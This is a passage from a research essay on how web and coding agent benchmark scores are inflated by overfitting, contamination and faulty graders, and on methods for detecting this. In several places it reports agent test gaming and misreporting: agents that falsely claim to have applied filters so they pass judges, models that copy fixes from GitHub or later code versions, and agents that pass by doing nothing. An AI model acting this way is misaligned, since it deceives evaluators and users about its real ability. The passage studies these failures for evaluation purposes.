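Another reason is that fewer of the new tasks can be solved with shortcuts. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It never uses the website's own menus or filters. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 tasks from the newer Online-Mind2Web, a difference of 29 percentage points, give or take 13. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones, so shortcuts and difficulty overlap, since some tasks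 are easy because a search engine can answer them.

The six main agents had to start on a given website and were told not to use Google Search. WebVoyager has no such rule. One of its tasks asks for a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and at least four stars, and an agent that gets stuck on the recipe site can look elsewhere. Someone planning dinner wouldn't mind that, though an employer that allows only approved websites would. Part of the drop in scores therefore comes from forbidding something that many users would accept.

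Overfitting on WebVoyager would most likely arise because it has only 15 websites, few enough for a developer to get to know every menu and date picker. A short list of sites also makes scores depend heavily on which sites are included, though it doesn't raise scores by itself. In later tests by Akkil and colleagues, Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

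The fourth difference is lenient grading. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer along with the screenshots, so an agent that wrongly reports having applied a filter can pass. On Online-Mind2Web attempts that people had labelled, this judge's verdicts matched the human labels 74% of the time with GPT-4o and 79% with o4-mini. Xue and colleagues' judge ignores the final answer and picks out the most relevant screenshots. Its verdicts matched the labels 84% of the time with GPT-4o and 86% with o4-mini. The GPT-4o version still gave Operator a success rate of 71.8%, ten points higher than the human judges did.

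Browser Use's 89% came from a procedure that favoured high scores. Its developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, although Akkil and colleagues found that many were only difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, the score would be 81%. The developers also used an automatic judge and checked by hand only the attempts it marked as failed or undecided. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks and the judge misclassifies a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The judge passes 63 successes and 3 failures, for a score of 66. Checking the 34 rejected attempts recovers the other 7 successes and raises the score to 73. This is 3 above the true figure because nobody checks the attempts that the judge passed.

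Difficulty, sites, rules and grading all changed between WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, so the drop in scores doesn't prove overfitting. Proving it would require new tasks that match the old ones in all four respects. Some overfitting is still plausible, especially for Browser Use and Agent-E, whose scores on easy tasks were far below their WebVoyager scores. But lenient grading and the ban on searching could also explain much of that gap.

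*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It contains 532 more demanding tasks for four of WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. GPT-4o had reached 42.8% on WebArena but got no more than 6.8% on these tasks. Unfamiliar sites can't explain the fall, because the sites were the same. Students who attempted a sample of the tasks got only about half of them right, mostly because they miscounted or overlooked an instruction. The researchers had also tested early ideas on a Claude-based agent and used its weaknesses to refine the tasks, which would lower the scores of similar agents.

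### Testing Operator again on WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues made a closer comparison in March 2026 by repairing WebVoyager instead of replacing it. Two people read all 643 original tasks and found many that testers could interpret differently. One task says to "book" a hotel near the Louvre when the agent only needs to find one. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Testers had been moving these dates forward by different amounts, which changes the difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. About 15% of the tasks hardly need a web agent. One is to find the men's 100 metres world record, which a language model probably already knows.

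Developers had also changed the test to suit themselves. Skyvern, another maker of web agents, replaced a request for a five-star cookie recipe with one for at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. Some teams counted a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block automated visitors) as a failure, and others didn't report what they did.

The repaired version has 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website, has written success criteria and uses dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent may retry after an outage but not after its own mistake. Two people judge each attempt, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

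Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. With 535 tasks, chance accounts for only about 4 points either way. Harder tasks explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Dropping the trivial tasks would lower 87% only to about 85%, even if Operator had passed all of them. Roughly 10% of the tasks in the new version need longer reasoning or navigation. If Operator failed all of those and did as well as before on the rest, it would still score 76%.

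The remaining difference could come from stricter grading, the requirement to stay on the named site, or changes to the websites since the first test. OpenAI had also left out an unknown number of tasks. Overfitting is another possible cause, but Akkil and colleagues changed too many things at once to isolate its effect. Their result still shows that the 87% depended a good deal on how OpenAI ran the test.

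All five authors list an affiliation with Emergence AI, and they tested only Operator, which competes with Emergence AI's own agent, Agent-E. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, and it is possible because the tasks and judging tool are public.

### Graders that fail good work

Most errors on WebArena are in the opposite direction, because graders that look for a stored solution often reject work that a person would accept. One task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored solution is that this can't be done because the site doesn't sort by rating, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed.

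To estimate how common such faults are, Miyai and colleagues excluded the map site and reviewed the 229 tasks that three agents had all failed. About 134 had a fault, either in the task or stored answer (75) or in how the grader checked the result (59). That is about 20% of the 684 tasks they considered, so they concluded that scores would level off near 80%. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher, because they didn't review tasks that at least one agent had passed. An agent tuned on the stored answers could still score above 80% by learning to give worse answers that match them, such as declaring the $20 purchase impossible.

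Xue and colleagues reproduce figures that show how much this matters for individual models. The figures come from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts labelled by people, and the table gives success rates on its WebArena attempts.

| Model | Human judges | WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

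The two strongest models lost the most. Human judges scored GPT-4o 9 points above Qwen, but under the rules it scored 4 points below. People agreed with only 79% of the passes given under the rules, so some bad work also passed.

In October 2026 Gan and colleagues found that WebArena-Lite still had faulty grading. They reviewed the attempts marked as failures for GPT-5.5 in four setups, and correcting the grades raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best setup rose from 30.9% to 38.2%. The grading errors had also made it look as if allowing more actions hurt performance. One version of the agent passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 actions but only 43 with a limit of 25. After the corrections, it passed 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues didn't check for false passes, so the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

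In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked beyond WebArena, sampling 150 attempts graded as failures from five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. The grade was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these the grader had rejected a valid result, and in the other 7 the task was broken. For instance, one agent marked as failing had correctly picked out the five single-book recommendations from a forum's top ten posts about books.

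WebArena had 5 wrong verdicts out of 23 and WorkArena, a benchmark of business software, had none out of 24. With samples this small, WebArena's true rate could be from 10% to 42% and WorkArena's could be as high as 14%. Deciding whether a verdict is wrong also takes some judgement, and on the 104 attempts that all the reviewers saw, the share they considered wrong ranged from 8% to 20%. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low.

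Miyai and colleagues found faults in 58.5% of the tasks they reviewed, a much higher rate, but they reviewed only tasks that three agents had failed. As agents improve, a larger share of their failures comes from faulty tasks. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks fails 60% of the benchmark, and a third of its failures come from the faulty tasks. For an agent that solves 90% of the sound tasks, the share is 71%.

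WebArena Verified is a repaired version of the benchmark. Its creators audited the tasks and their stored answers, replaced the graders with ones that always give the same verdict on the same result, and now keep numbered versions of the data, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 scored 60.1% in that paper's test. OpenAI reports 65.4% for the same model, so using a different harness still affects scores after the tasks are repaired.

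### Has the gap closed?

In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that web agents' WebVoyager scores were inflated. The best agents have since scored even higher on Online-Mind2Web. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports 92.8% for a model that sees only screenshots, and by April, Browser Use had reported 97%.

However, these scores don't all come from the same kind of judge. Müller explains in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that Browser Use built its own. Its agent now writes code to extract data, and a judge that relies on screenshots may treat the results as made up. But the rules of OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* withhold agents' answers from the automatic judge, because false claims in them had led to too many passes. A judge for agents that write code has to avoid both rejecting real data and passing agents because of false claims.

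The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Steel.dev lists results from Yutori, a company that makes web agents, in which human judges gave Claude 4.0 61.0% and Claude 4.5 55.0%, while the automatic judge gave them 47.7% and 59.3%. Scores for the same systems also differ between published tables. Müller's table lists an agent called TinyFish at 81%, and Steel.dev's lists it at 90%.

Browser Use reached 97% by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tune the harness automatically in sessions of 20 rounds. Müller, who runs the company, writes that this process naturally overfits to single tasks and that most of the time spent merging its changes went into rejecting overfitted ones. The tuning used only training tasks, and Müller reports improvements on older datasets outside the tuning data, which is reasonable evidence that some of the gain is general. But the 97% is a score on all 300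 tasks of a public benchmark that developers have had since 2025, so the benchmark can no longer measure how well an agent does on new tasks.

Cheaper and older systems still score far below GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports that a small open model improved from 29.3% to 38.0% after training on 20,000 examples of web tasks. SeeAct, an older harness, scored 30.7% with GPT-4o in Xue and colleagues' test, and Princeton HAL's *SeeAct* results page lists 42.3% with GPT-5. The better model helped, but SeeAct with GPT-5 is still about 50 points below GPT-5.4's result.

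GPT-5.4 also scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified, 25 points lower than on Online-Mind2Web, even though developers have had years to tune agents on WebArena's older websites. In 2025, by contrast, agents scored higher on the established benchmark than on the new one. In both cases, the gap alone is not enough evidence of overfitting.

Newer benchmarks cover many more sites. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites, including specialised ones for finance and industry. Some tasks require the agent to find the right page and extract the correct answer from it. If a change to a site breaks a task, the researchers plan to replace it with another of similar difficulty.

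## How can overfitting be detected?

A lower score on a new benchmark can have many causes. Researchers have tried to isolate overfitting by building new tasks the same way as the old ones, asking models questions they could answer only from memory, disguising old tasks, and checking how agents passed tasks. Each of these methods can produce false positives.

### Fresh tasks made by the same recipe

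Anyone can apply SWE-bench's method to newer code changes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) automated this in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, collecting 1,319 tasks from issues opened since January 2024 in 93 Python projects. The best agent they tested, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 19.25% of them, compared with 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

That drop is far too large to be chance, but the new tasks also need larger fixes. Their original fixes changed 3.3 files on average, with a median of two, whereas *RepoMirage* (2026) notes that more than 80% of Verified tasks need changes to only one file. The agent completed 48% of the new tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files. Larger fixes could therefore explain much of the drop, and a fairer comparison would use only tasks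 with fixes of similar size.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for overfitting to particular projects. The agent completed 22.96% of the 216 new tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the 1,103 from other projects, even though the SWE-bench projects are larger, and larger projects are usually harder. But the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

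### Comparing how far agents fall

If fresh tasks are harder, every agent's score should fall, but the score of an agent that has overfitted to the old tasks should fall further than the scores of others of similar ability. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) provides data for this comparison. Each model was run five times in the same simple harness, both on Verified and on fresh tasks from March and April 2025. The published percentages imply 105 fresh tasks. In the table, the relative fall is the share of its Verified score that a model lost on the fresh tasks.

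| Model | Verified | Fresh tasks | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 35% |

Every model's score fell, so the fresh tasks are probably harder. Some may also be faulty, because a language model did the quality checks that people had done for Verified. When it judged whether a task's tests were fair, it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched them 56% of the time.

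The two DeepSeek versions are the most useful comparison because their fresh scores are almost equal. The March version was 4.5 points ahead on Verified but 0.6 points behind on the fresh tasks, as would be expected if it had learned something specific to the benchmark. The difference between these two gaps is 5.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points from run-to-run variation alone. If the two versions' success rates on a given task typically differ by 30 points, the choice of 105 tasks contributes a further standard error of about 3 points. On fresh tasks from January 2025, the March version was 2.6 points ahead, so the evidence for overfitting is weak.

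Differences in how far agents' scores fall on a fresh test set are harder to interpret when the agents differ a lot in ability. Suppose the fresh set has as many easy tasks as the old one, but very hard tasks in place of the medium ones. A weak agent that solves only easy tasks will keep its score, while a strong agent that also solved the medium tasks will score lower even if it hasn't overfitted. The comparison also can't detect overfitting that all the agents share. If they have all memorised the same Django fixes, all their scores will fall, as they would if the new tasks were harder.

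*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score on Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, which leaves little room for the top agents' scores on it to differ. Comparing how far their scores drop on fresh tasks is then almost the same as comparing their scores on those tasks, and doing so reliably takes many tasks. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks, with a new batch each month, but only tasks written after a model's training data ended are certain to be new to that model.

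### Before and after the training cutoff

If a benchmark's tasks are dated, evaluators can run a similar test without a second benchmark. They split the tasks at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and check whether the model does better on the older ones. If it does, the cause might be contamination, or the older tasks might be easier.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings, compares older and newer tasks of the same difficulty. The agents had no consistent advantage on the older tasks. The groups of tasks were small and the cutoff dates were approximate, so this result rules out only a large advantage.

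The fresh tasks that Zhang and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended around November 2024. Yet the model's success rate was fairly stable across tasks dated from early 2024 to early 2025, dipping slightly at the end of 2024 and then recovering. Having a project's public history in the training data apparently gave it little advantage. Tasks from a famous benchmark may be different, because copies and discussions of them are widespread online.

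### Memory probes

A memory probe tests whether a model can produce something it can't work out from the information provided. Prathifkumar and colleagues gave two Claude models the text of a bug report and asked which files the fix had changed. The models saw neither the code nor a list of files. For comparison, they used recent SWE-rebench tasks and 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs. The BeetleBox issues came from five Python projects that aren't in SWE-bench. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

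| Tasks | Number | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

They report that results for naming every file were almost six times better on Verified than on BeetleBox (the actual ratio is 5.3) and about three times better than on SWE-rebench.

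Part of this gap comes from the number of files each fix changes. Most Verified fixes change a single file, so the model usually needs to name only one. On BeetleBox, the model named at least one correct file far more often than it named them all, so many of those fixes must change several files. Counting at least one correct file as a success reduces the ratio from 5.3 to 1.7. But this measure favours BeetleBox, because a fix with more files gives the model more chances to name one, so the fair ratio is probably between the two. When the models also received a list of the project's files, they named at least one correct file about as often on the January SWE-rebench tasks as on Verified.

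Familiarity with famous projects might explain the rest. A model that knows Django well could guess where a bug is without having seen that bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a similar probe on several groups of tasks, asking for one file. One group came from seven other well-known projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch.

| Tasks | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models |
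|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

On average, the models did equally well on newer issues from SWE-bench's twelve projects and on issues from seven other projects. If special knowledge of the twelve projects explained the high scores, the models should have done better on the newer issues from those projects. Their advantage is therefore mostly limited to the older issues in the benchmark. Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the twelve projects, but these averages support only the first conclusion.

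Even the first isn't certain, because a model may have learned more about a project as it was a few years ago, when the old issues arose, than about files added since. Old issues from the same projects would be a better control if no benchmark had used them.

Reproducing exact text is stronger evidence of memorization than guessing a file. Liang and colleagues gave models the lines just before each change and checked whether they continued with the original fix word for word. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and seven other models did so in 11.7% to 21.4%. However, some changes are so short that a good programmer would write the same line, and this probe had no fresh tasks for comparison. A related probe, which did include newer tasks, removed whole functions from a file and asked the model to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9%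 of the five-token sequences it wrote matched the original on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

These probes show that a model has probably seen a task, but they don't measure how much this raised its score, since an agent that can search the code might have solved the task anyway. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect by removing tasks it identifies as contaminated and recalculating the scores. The top ten scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on Verified, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages.

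The effect was larger on hard tasks. On Verified tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, all ten submissions lost more than 20% of their score, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks. Contamination would produce this pattern, because remembering a solution helps most on tasks an agent would otherwise fail. But removing tasks also lowers a score if they are easier than the rest, so the comparison needs a control model that couldn't have seen them.

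### Disguising old tasks

An evaluator can also change how a task looks without changing the problem. If an agent relies on memory of the original, its score should fall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, made four kinds of change to SWE-bench Verified:

- They reworded the bug report.
- They renamed the project's files, functions and other parts consistently. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`.
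- They changed the order of functions and classes within files.
- They rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same, bug included.

For the last two changes, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. For renaming, a program translated the agent's commands back to the original names before running them.

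| Model | Original tasks | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points when all four changes were combined. Gemini had the largest drop, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming had the biggest effect of any single change, while rewording the bug report made no difference for two models and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2 points. Agents also took many more actions on the disguised tasks. In one Django task, an agent went from 37 actions to 217, mostly exploring the project, and produced the same fix.

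Disguising file names can make a task harder even for a model that has never seen the project, because good names tell any programmer where to look. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), disguising only the file paths cut the rate at which a small Qwen model found the right file on SWE-bench Lite from 62.3% to 42.0%. Some of that drop may have come from losing the useful information in the names, rather than from losing names the model recognized.

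To test this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to 110 fresh SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, and they conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. But the sample is too small to rule out that the disguise was just as harmful on fresh tasks. On Verified, the model lost 24% of its passes. The same relative loss here would be four or five tasks, and the exact test requires a loss of at least six to reach significance.

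The number of actions is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the fresh tasks, so the model apparently relied more on familiar names in the Verified tasks. But the disguise also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, from 70.4 to 65.7, so part of the effect is not specific to the benchmark.

Whether this familiarity counts as overfitting depends on what the agent will be used for. Already knowing Django's names and layout makes an agent more useful to someone who maintains Django, but not to a bank with a private codebase. The score on disguised tasks is probably a better guide for the bank.

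### Agents that should fail

A simple check on a benchmark is to run an agent that can't do the work. Zhu and colleagues did this on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, with an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. On these tasks, the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking database unchanged, including one that does nothing.

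Another useless agent, which included the whole database in its reply, passed 40% of the tasks, including the few where the grader only looks for certain text in the reply. The simple search agent that solved half of a sample of WebVoyager tasks is a less extreme baseline of this kind.

An agent that reads the airline's rules and correctly refuses a request leaves the database unchanged, as does an agent that does nothing, so the score can't distinguish them. A high baseline for the do-nothing agent therefore doesn't show that other agents passed by doing nothing. An evaluator can report impossible tasks separately or require the agent to explain its refusal.

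Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers such faults under two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a pass shows the agent completed the task. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity. A held-out set with the same faults would not expose them, so an agent could learn to give up more often and score higher on both the public and the hidden tasks.

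### Reading the logs

An agent's logs show how it reached its answer, which its score doesn't. Kapoor et al. used a language model to read logs from four of the nine benchmarks on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They found agents that had looked up answers online. They also found that a harness for τ-bench's airline tasks had leaked benchmark data, and they withdrew its results. Liu (2026) reports in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the harness included worked examples for the model to imitate, some of which were tasks from the benchmark itself.

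Models didn't always score higher with the leaking harness. In Liu's figures for the tasks that involve the booking database, GPT-4.1 scored 51% with the leaking harness and 29% with another harness written for τ-bench. DeepSeek-V3 scored 22% with the leaking harness and 38% with the other. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the leak.

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, used a language model to search its evaluation logs, and people checked every case that the model flagged as successful cheating. When five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, the search found two tasks solved by reading a later version of the code, both by o3. Across CAISI's benchmarks, unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. The search may have missed some cases, and other tests have found far more copying,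 including one on SWE-Bench Pro in which a model took hundreds of fixes from GitHub.

An agent that finds an answer online might have solved the task anyway. Without access to GitHub, that model still solved about two thirds of the same tasks. Repeating suspicious attempts with the source of the answer blocked therefore gives a better estimate of score inflation than counting them. Logs also contain little evidence of what a model remembers from training, unless the model mentions it while working.

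### Why measurement faults come first

A measurement fault can look just like overfitting. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models attempted τ-bench's airline tasks with two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which was written for this benchmark, and Generalist, which is meant for many kinds of work. Generalist scored 13 points lower on the 41 tasks that involve the database. A reader could reasonably suspect that Tool-Calling had been tuned to the benchmark, or that a general agent has to give up accuracy.

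Liu instead traced the gap to the grader, which runs only when a conversation formally ends. Generalist often stopped without formally ending the conversation. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of Generalist's, and the leaderboard had recorded the rest as failures. Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared.

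Most of that gain came from tasks where the agent only has to look something up. The grader passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. The tie therefore shows only that the two harnesses do equally well under this grader, which doesn't establish that they would serve customers equally well. But some of the new passes were clearly earned. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed attempts had made the required change.

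Logs can also be wrong. To calculate a score, the τ-bench grader carries out the correct actions itself, and the leaderboard's archive stored them in the agent's list of actions. This affected 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct solution, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that the agent had memorised the answer.

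A new version of the grader can also change old scores. When Liu regraded saved attempts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a program misread the format of four files from the telecom tasks, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Within five weeks, the leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the three faults Liu reported. They also added warnings but have not changed the archived scores.

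A difference in score also can't show which agent has overfitted if it is smaller than the error from faulty tests. OpenAI found that at least a sixth of Verified's tasks were faulty. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that neighbouring agents in Verified's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests.

### An order for the tests

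It makes sense to start with cheap checks that could make the later ones misleading:

1. **Check the measurement.** Count how many attempts the grader actually graded, and use the same grader version, time limit and computing resources for all scores. Regrade a sample of attempts by hand, including some failures.
2. **Run agents that should fail.** Try one that does nothing, one that lists every possible answer and, for web tasks, one that only uses a search engine. Report the tasks they pass separately.
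3. **Read the harness and the logs.** Search the harness for task names, stored solutions and rules for particular sites, and check successful attempts for answers found during the test. Repeat those attempts with the source blocked. If a program tuned the agent, the compression test can help show whether its gains depend on particular tasks.
4. **Probe the model's memory.** Ask the same questions about benchmark tasks, old issues that no benchmark has used, and issues from after the training cutoff.
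5. **Disguise the old tasks.** Apply the same changes to enough fresh tasks to measure how much harder the disguise makes them.
6. **Test on fresh tasks.** Match them to the old ones by size of fix and difficulty, and compare the agent's fall with that of similarly able agents.

Someone who only wants to know how well an agent handles new work can run the first two checks and then skip to testing it on fresh tasks drawn from that work. The other steps help explain why a score fell.

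## How well do benchmark scores predict usefulness in real work?

An agent can score 80% on properly held-out tasks and still be less useful than that figure suggests, because a grader may accept work that users would not. How much this matters depends on whether people are using the score to rank agents, to track how fast agents are improving, or to forecast how often an agent will succeed in a particular workplace.

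Suppose 40% of agent A's patches and 80% of agent B's pass the tests, and reviewers would accept half of the passing patches from either agent. The ranking is right, and B is twice as successful as A, but a manager who expects B to complete 80% of tasks will get usable work on only 40%. The ranking can also be wrong if reviewers accept a larger share of one agent's passing patches than the other's, and the trend in scores can be wrong if that share changes over time.

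### Maintainers review the patches

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this mismatch on SWE-bench Verified. It asked four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them for a separate check.

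The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood when each issue arose. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing new tests, both of which favoured the agents. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

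Maintainers don't always agree, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them as 90% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

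After this adjustment, the average pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

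The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points if the true figure were 54% and 29 points if it were 80%, so it is large either way. The gap was also similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so it doesn't depend on maintainers being fussy about final details. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard.

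### Why the gap is mostly not overfitting

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

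The maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests graded, so the gap between their results is part of *p* − *u*, the mismatch between grader and user. Memorisation might even make this gap smaller, since maintainers should accept a copy of the original fix about as often as other human patches.

Overfitting could still have affected the scores. If a model remembered some of the fixes, both its test score and its acceptance rate would be too high, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal it. Training could also widen the gap between them. A model rewarded only for passing tests isn't trained to follow a project's conventions, and it would neglect them on new tasks too.

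METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one harness and three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already part of their code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models score far higher on the benchmark, and maintainers might accept a different share of their passing patches.

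### Does the ranking survive?

METR also expressed its results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The table shows how many patches passed the tests and the time horizon under each standard.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon, tests | Horizon, maintainers |
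|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first under both standards, but GPT-5 drops from second on the tests to joint last in the maintainers' judgments. METR's time horizon estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so it had to extrapolate. The top three models also passed almost the same number of tasks, so the tests can't separate them. Still, a buyer choosing between GPT-5 and Opus 4 would have learned something from the maintainers' judgments that the test results didn't show.

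*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings across more models. The paper comes from Explyt, which makes a coding assistant. The team built 16 Java scenarios from what programmers said they had done that day or the day before, and from common requests in anonymised product data. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once relaxed and once mildly rude, which makes 32 sessions per agent. Another model, GPT-5.4, scores each session on the result, how well the agent followed instructions, how well it used tools, its avoidable mistakes and how pleasant it was to work with. The quality index is the average of these five scores and the pass rate on automatic checks.

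They then compared how 11 models ranked on this index with how they ranked on 11 public benchmarks. The highest rank correlation was 0.82, with APEX-Agents-AA, a benchmark of agent tasks, but only seven of the models had scores on it. The rough 95% interval is 0.2 to 0.97, and 0.82 is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 11 correlations. Two correlations were negative, at −0.41 for IFBench, a test of following instructions, and −0.25 for the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench. With only 11 models, the true correlation could be weakly positive even where the measured one is −0.41.

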